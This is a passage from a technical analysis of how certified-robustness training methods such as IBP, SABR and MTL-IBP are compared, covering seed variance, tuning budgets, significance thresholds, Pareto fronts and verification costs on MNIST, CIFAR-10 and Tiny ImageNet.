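On MNIST at 0.3, retuned IBP reaches 93.80% certified accuracy, higher than every published result for the newer methods. Mao and colleagues report that, in relative terms, IBP's certified error used to be 8.15% larger than the best method's and is now 2.48% larger, or 1.3% larger when computed from three-seed means.

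This case also shows that a seed test can't detect differences in tuning and code. The difference between two single runs at this radius has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, so the published lead of 0.52 points was about three times the noise. That lead would have passed a significance test, but most of it disappeared once IBP had the same tuning and code.

The code alone can affect results as much as the method. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller five-layer network, CNN5, with the same settings in their own library and in De Palma and colleagues' code. Judging by the accuracies, the task was probably MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3.

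| Method | Library of Mao and colleagues | Code of De Palma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92.88% | 81.81% |
| SABR | 92.62% | 90.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 92.49% | 91.45% |

IBP leads MTL-IBP by 0.39 points in the first column and trails it by 9.64 in the second. The comparison favours the first column because the settings were tuned in that column's library, and IBP's natural accuracy of only 93.16% in the second suggests that this run went wrong. Still, someone with only the second column would have concluded that MTL-IBP is a large improvement over IBP.

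Kaulen and colleagues retuned four of the methods again with their automated search. The results changed most on Tiny ImageNet. They list two configurations for each method, and the last column below gives the higher certified accuracy of the two.

| Method | Published | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 17.87% | 19.82% | 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 17.93% | 22.14% | 22.20% |
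| SABR | 20.46% | 20.96% | 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 26.09% | 27.73% | 30.67% |

SABR gained 7.90 points over its result in the earlier benchmark, more than MTL-IBP's 6.77-point lead there. The gap is now 1.81 points, and this SABR network has slightly higher natural accuracy (40.61% vs. 39.75%). MTL-IBP's earlier lead was far too large to be seed noise, but it came mostly from the difference between the two configurations.

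Mao and colleagues may have missed this because of how they tuned SABR. They mostly kept the published size of the small box and, where many images withstood attack but lacked a certificate, tried only larger boxes. Their SABR network on Tiny ImageNet had few such images, with 20.96% of all images certified and 21.16% withstanding attack. This small gap suggests that the network was over-regularized and that a smaller box might have helped. Kaulen and colleagues allowed boxes down to a thousandth of the full radius, but they also changed the ramp, the optimiser and the batch size, so the box may not account for the whole gain.

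On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their best certified accuracies are 64.61% for MTL-IBP and 64.49% for SABR, and this 0.12-point difference agrees with the Welch test above. CROWN-IBP reached 60.94%, which halves MTL-IBP's lead over it from 7.30 to 3.67 points. At 8/255, the highest certified accuracies among the listed configurations are 35.35% for IBP, 35.27% for MTL-IBP, 34.96% for SABR and 34.41% for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP's large deficit at this radius has shrunk to less than a point.

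On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP scored highest at 94.00%, followed by MTL-IBP at 93.73%. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have lowered MTL-IBP's score more than IBP's because its networks are harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this task, and they urge caution about further small improvements. They also conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

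Tuning on the test set inflates all these figures to some extent, and each comes from a single run selected out of 300. A lucky seed can add about a point on CIFAR-10, but it can't account for the eight points that SABR gained on Tiny ImageNet.

### Is half a point a sensible threshold?

Kaulen and colleagues use 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw over three seeds, as the threshold for a significant difference. Any threshold is better than ranking methods by hundredths of a point, but this one is too low. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. If a single run's true standard deviation were 0.5 points, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 0.5 points 48% of the time.

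The maximum they observed probably overstates the typical deviation, which partly makes up for this. The next table instead uses the pooled deviations from Mao and colleagues' benchmark. Its last column gives the difference that two runs of one method would exceed only 5% of the time.

| Setting | Chance that two runs differ by over 0.5 points | 5% threshold in points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.16 |
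| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 40% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32% | 0.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17% | 0.72 |

A single threshold can't fit all these settings. It should be about twice as high for CIFAR-10. It is too high for MNIST, where the benchmark's six methods differ by at most 0.33 points at radius 0.1 and 0.30 points at radius 0.3, so no difference between them could reach the threshold.

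The choice of threshold matters little for the main conclusions of Kaulen and colleagues. Their comparison with earlier results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet has 24 entries. Certified accuracy improves by more than 0.5 points in 14 of them, and 12 of these also pass the stricter thresholds. The other two are gains at 2/255, of 0.75 points for MTL-IBP and 0.83 points for SABR. Natural accuracy improves by more than 0.5 points in 22 entries, and all 22 exceed the corresponding 5% threshold, though one only barely.

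The stricter thresholds are still valid only if nobody selected the runs by their results. Picking the best result from a large search favours the new method, while using the best of three runs as the baseline favours the old one, and these biases may not cancel out.

### Does seed variance exceed most published gains?

Le and Cao argue that most published improvements in certified robustness are smaller than the variation between seeds. Their highest seed deviations, 28.9 points on MNIST and 11.8 on the Mars frost images, exceed every gain in their survey of 11 papers. To allow for having only ten seeds, they tested whether the true deviation exceeds the two largest gains, 9.85 and 8.5 points, with the statistic

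(n − 1) · s² / g²

where s is the measured deviation and g the gain. For the Mars images and a gain of 8.5 points this is 9 × 11.8²/8.5² = 17.3, with a p-value of 0.046. Against 9.85 points the p-value is 0.17. On MNIST the deviation exceeds both gains beyond reasonable doubt. They conclude that the published results are probably unconvincing.

The p-value overstates the strength of the Mars result. The deviation of 11.8 points is the largest of six, one for each radius tested. The other five are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, well below 8.5. Correcting for the choice among six radii could raise the p-value to as much as 0.27.

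A more serious problem is that the deviations come from networks without certified training, tested at radii where the certified share falls steeply. The networks in the survey's bound-based papers are trained for robustness at the radius used for testing. For the benchmark's six certified methods, the largest deviation over three seeds is 0.68 points, and even the upper end of the rough interval around that estimate is near four points.

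The argument also compares a gain with the wrong quantity. A standard deviation describes how much one run varies, whereas a gain is a difference between two results. With n runs per method and equal deviations σ, its standard error is

σ · √(2/n).

The standard error of the difference between two methods is 1.41σ for single runs, 0.82σ for means of three and 0.63σ for means of five. Comparing a gain with σ, as Le and Cao do, is therefore too lenient for papers that report single runs and too strict for papers that report averages. A gain smaller than σ can be real if it is averaged over enough runs.

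With seed deviations measured in certified training, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is 0.60 points. The largest gain in the survey, CROWN-IBP's 9.85 points over IBP at 2/255, is about 16 times that. The older recipes may have been noisier than the current ones, but the seed deviation would have to be about 3.6 points, eight times the pooled value, for chance to plausibly explain the gain at the 5% level. SABR's gain of 7.26 points is also well beyond this noise. The smallest gain, 2.04 points, belongs to a network built from L-infinity distance neurons, and the deviations measured for bound-based training may not apply to it.

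But the survey records only the largest gain in each paper, and many published differences are much smaller. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the published results for SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP differ from the IBP result by +0.16, +0.13, −0.32 and +0.47 points. All four differences are smaller in magnitude than 0.50 points, the standard error of the difference between two single runs at that radius. Le and Cao's conclusion is therefore right for this setting, although the evidence for it does not come from their own measurements. They are also right that papers should report uncertainty, because readers of those four results could not tell that the differences were within the noise.

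## How should a comparison be run so that its result can be trusted?

A trustworthy comparison gives both methods the same tuning budget, then retrains the chosen configurations with seeds that played no part in the choice. Detecting a true gap of half a point on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 7 to 13 runs per method, more than most groups have used. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the training images for tuning. Give every method the same number of trials, with search ranges wide enough to include its published settings.
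2. Pick configurations by a rule chosen in advance, such as the highest certified accuracy above a given natural accuracy.
3. Retrain them on all the training images with fresh seeds, and certify every network with the same verifier and time limit.
4. Publish the result of every run, the mean, the standard deviation and the number of configurations tried. Give the full schedule too, including batch size, ramp shape, decay points and training radius.

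Tuning on held-out images matters because, as described earlier, tuning on the test set made results look better than they were.

### Comparing fronts instead of single results

Certified accuracy alone doesn't show how much natural accuracy was lost to achieve it. Of the two published MTL-IBP results at 2/255 compared earlier, the one from Mao and colleagues has higher certified accuracy but lower natural accuracy than the one from De Palma and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's whole Pareto front of natural and certified accuracy.

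They leave out the extreme ends of the fronts, where SABR and MTL-IBP turn into adversarial training. At 2/255, a configuration must reach at least 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy to be included. If a front has more than five configurations, they group those with nearly identical accuracies and run the complete verifier on one from each group.

The fronts show differences that a ranking by certified accuracy would miss. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, SABR is best at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods have points on the combined front, and IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest at high natural accuracy.

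Hypervolume summarises a front in one number. With two accuracies, it is the area of all the points that some configuration on the front matches or beats on both. With natural accuracy as the first factor in each product, the two published MTL-IBP results together cover

0.7882 × 0.6441 + (0.8011 − 0.7882) × 0.6324 = 0.516.

One configuration found by Kaulen and colleagues, with 79.87% natural and 64.54% certified accuracy, has a hypervolume of 0.515 by itself. Hypervolume can't show where two fronts differ, so it should be reported alongside the plotted fronts.

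### An equal budget can still be too small

The next table gives the hypervolumes that Kaulen and colleagues report for Tiny ImageNet after different numbers of trials. The first column is the number of trials in each of the three searches per method. The hypervolumes appear to be based on certified accuracy from incomplete verifiers.

| Trials per search | SABR | MTL-IBP | Lead of MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
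| 10 | 0.0851 | 0.1032 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.1030 | 0.1125 | 9% |
| 75 | 0.1102 | 0.1129 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1124 | 0.1136 | 1% |

Both methods had the same budget in every row, but stopping at 50 trials would have shown a clear lead for MTL-IBP only because SABR took longer to tune. Plotting the hypervolume against the number of trials shows whether a method was still improving when the search ended.

Methods given the same number of trials can also use different amounts of computing time. At 2/255, the search took 96 hours for IBP and 237 for MTL-IBP, so IBP could have run about 2.5 times as many trials in the time MTL-IBP took. Matching either trials or computing time is defensible if the paper states which it matched.

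### Lucky configurations

As noted earlier, luck helps decide which configurations reach the front, because the search trains each one only once. Noise alone can even produce something that looks like a trade-off. Suppose 300 configurations were equally good, and their natural and certified accuracies varied independently from run to run. The expected number on the front would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/300 ≈ 6.3.

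This is only an illustration, since real configurations differ in quality, but a front with several points is not by itself evidence of a trade-off.

The remedy is to retrain every configuration on the front with fresh seeds, plot the averages, and drop any configuration that another now beats on both measures. For ten configurations and three seeds, this takes 30 training runs, a tenth of the 300 in the search. Picking the best of these averages still introduces some selection bias, though less than the search did, so the final figures should come from another set of seeds.

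### How many runs are needed

The number of runs depends on the seed standard deviation σ and on the smallest true gap δ that the comparison should detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), the number per method is approximately

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² + 1 ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ² + 1.

The formula adds 1 because σ has to be estimated from the same runs. With σ = 0.3 points, a gap of 0.5 points needs 7 runs per method and a gap of 0.3 points needs 17. The run counts in the table come directly from the t-distribution, so they can differ from the formula's by one. Three of the table's rows use the pooled deviations from the benchmark of Mao and colleagues.

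| Seed deviation in points | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (Tiny ImageNet) | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.35 (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.42 (CIFAR-10, 2/255) | 32 | 13 | 4 |

With the usual three runs per method, a comparison can reliably detect a true gap only if it is at least about three times the standard deviation across seeds. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, that is 1.3 points. MTL-IBP's measured lead over SABR at that radius was 0.38 points, and confirming a gap of that size would take about 20 runs of each method.

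A pooled standard deviation is a better basis for planning than a new estimate from three runs, which is often far too low. The number of runs should also be set in advance, because adding seeds until the difference becomes significant produces false positives far more than 5% of the time.

### What the runs cost

Mao and colleagues list training and certification times for each method. For MTL-IBP, they are as follows, in hours on one graphics processor:

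| Setting | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.1 | 16 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 42 | 1.4 |

At 2/255, one run takes 85 hours, so 7 runs take 595 hours and 17 take 1,445. A SABR run takes about 51 hours. Comparing the two methods on one processor would take 40 days with 7 runs each and 96 days with 17 runs each. Using the pooled deviation of 0.42 points at this radius would raise the number of runs from 7 to 13 and from 17 to 32.

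Cheaper verification would therefore help most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On Tiny ImageNet, nearly all the time goes into training.

### Shorter time limits

The verifier spends much of its time on images it never resolves. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, 328 of the 10,000 test images withstood attack but were still uncertified when the verifier stopped. At up to 1,000 seconds each, these images could account for all 75 hours of verification.

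Kaulen and colleagues cut the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and recovered largely the same fronts. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are reductions by factors of 6.3 and 7.0, although they describe the saving as more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds per image, which roughly halved the verification time.

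If the same savings applied to Mao and colleagues' benchmark, an MTL-IBP run would take about 22 hours instead of 85. Comparing MTL-IBP with SABR over 7 runs each would then take about 10 days instead of 40. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different verifiers and hardware.

A shorter verification time limit lowers certified accuracy somewhat, and it may reduce it more for a method whose networks are harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for finding good configurations and long ones for the final published accuracies. When two methods score close together, it would make sense to verify one network from each at both limits and check that the gap stays the same.

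The choice between complete verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues certified the same networks with two of them, MN-BaB and OVAL, and the results differed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

Certifying only some of the test images is a poor way to save time. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the sampling error of the difference in certified accuracy between two networks at 2/255 grows from about 0.4 points to 1.2.

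### Incomplete verification as a proxy

The table gives the rank correlation between the results of the fast, incomplete verifiers that Kaulen and colleagues used during the search and those of the complete verifier. Each correlation is calculated over the configurations on one front, with the number of configurations in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
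| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The proxy is reliable at 8/255 but inconsistent elsewhere. The value of 1.00 for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet means little because it comes from only two configurations, whose rankings can only agree or disagree completely. The values of 0.33 and 0.39 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table omits configurations that failed to reach the front, so the proxy may still be good at identifying poor ones.

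The proxy is unsuitable for comparing methods at small radii. At 2/255, interval bounds rank the six methods in exactly the opposite order to a complete verifier (see the earlier table of verifiers). A reasonable compromise is to use the proxy to shortlist candidates within each method, and to run complete verification on more of them where the proxy correlates poorly with the complete verifier's results.

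### Paired tests on the same images

Two networks tend to fail on the same images, and a paired test takes advantage of this. McNemar's test ignores the images on which both networks succeed or both fail. If b images have a certificate only for the first network and c only for the second, the statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Two networks trained with different methods at 2/255 differ on about 1,510 of the 10,000 images. The difference between b and c must then exceed 1.96 × √1,510, or about 76 images (0.76 points), to be significant at the 5% level.

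McNemar's test compares two trained networks. It can't show that one training method is better than the other, because another seed might reverse the result. With several runs per method, a bootstrap can account for uncertainty from both the seeds and the test images. It repeatedly draws runs and images at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gap between the methods each time, using the same images for both. The spread of these gaps shows how uncertain the original gap is, though it tends to overstate the uncertainty slightly. Anyone can run the bootstrap if the paper includes the outcome for every image and run.

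### Varying more than the seed

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation on five ordinary machine-learning tasks, including image classification, language understanding and protein binding. For each source, they trained 200 times while holding the others fixed.

Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples or repeating the hyperparameter search. None of the tasks involved certified training, so these proportions may not carry over to it.

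Holding a source fixed makes the runs look more consistent, but the average of many such runs can still be wrong. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the average correlation between runs that share the fixed choices, the variance of the mean of k runs is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V.

The second term does not shrink as k grows. With ρ = 0.5, ten runs give a variance of 0.55V, and even an unlimited number gives 0.5V, the same as two independent runs. Similarly, when Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, many runs were at best about as good as two independent ones.

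Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was much better, with 100 runs as informative as between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. This took 21 hours, while repeating the search for each run took 1,070.

In certified training, a new seed changes several sources of variation at once, but the training images, test images and tuned configuration stay the same. Running more seeds therefore can't reveal a poor search for that configuration, such as the one that apparently left SABR almost eight points short on Tiny ImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues merged the three searches for each method into one front. Showing the three fronts separately would reveal how much the outcome depends on the search, without more training.

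Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often common decision rules give the wrong answer. Comparing single runs, with a threshold based on typical published gains, gave false positives in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Applying the same threshold to averages of 50 runs reduced false positives to under 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, because the threshold did not shrink as the averages became more precise.

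One recommended test is to estimate the probability that a single run of method A beats a single run of method B. A counts as better if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and extends past 0.75. This rule had about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

For normally distributed results with equal deviations, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ. At 2/255 this is 0.40 points, a reasonable minimum for an improvement worth reporting. On MNIST at 0.1 it is only 0.06 points, or six test images, so the size of the gap must still be judged separately. The rule also requires more than a few runs. If there are only three pairs and A wins them all, the bootstrap interval recommended for this test has zero width, although two equally good methods would produce that result one time in eight.

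### What the two libraries provide

CTBENCH, a library by Mao and colleagues, implements the six certified methods and two forms of adversarial training in one framework and treats batch normalisation the same way for all of them. Mao and colleagues have released the code and trained networks, and their paper lists the selected settings, so others can check the published results or rerun a baseline.

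RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* covers the same six certified methods and three more, and connects them to the complete verifier α,β-CROWN. It includes the search procedure of Kaulen and colleagues. The user sets the number of trials, the search seed and minimum accuracies, and can split off a validation set with one option. The search returns the configurations on the front and saves their networks.

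The example in the documentation selects the saved network with the highest certified accuracy on the validation images, then evaluates it on the test images. This gives an unbiased estimate for that one network. Estimating the method's average performance requires retraining the configuration with new seeds, a step the user has to add.

Kaulen and colleagues also used different batch-normalisation rules for different methods. They followed De Palma and colleagues for SABR and MTL-IBP, and Shi and colleagues for IBP and CROWN-IBP. They say it is unclear whether this affects the results. Under these settings, IBP and MTL-IBP therefore differ in batch normalisation as well as in the loss. A few runs with the rules swapped would show whether the batch-normalisation difference matters.

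### Groups with little compute

Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that fair evaluation of these methods may limit the field to groups with large computing facilities. Tuning MTL-IBP and SABR at 2/255 took them 464 hours, and verifying the two fronts took about 2,900 more. The 100-second limit reduces the total from about 3,360 hours to 900, which is still a lot for a small group. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the field aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

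A group can avoid training the baseline itself by reusing other groups' results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, provide the trained networks from their fronts for download. But comparing against a single published network limits precision. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.42 points, the gap must exceed about 0.8 points to be significant, however many times the group runs its new method. The published network may also have performed unusually well by chance.

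The three-run averages of Mao and colleagues are a better baseline. If a new method is run seven times and compared with them, the required gap falls to about 0.6 points. The comparison is fair only if the new method uses the same code, verifier and time limit, and has been tuned no more than the baseline.

The objection is strongest for claims about small gains. A group that can run each method only three times can demonstrate an improvement of two points at 2/255, but not one of 0.3 points. Larger groups can't demonstrate such a small gain either if they publish single runs, so asking for repeats does not put small groups at a special disadvantage. The tuning budget is harder to equalise, because a group with more computing power can search longer. Publishing results at several budgets, such as 25, 50 and 100 trials, would let a smaller group compare its method at a budget it can match.
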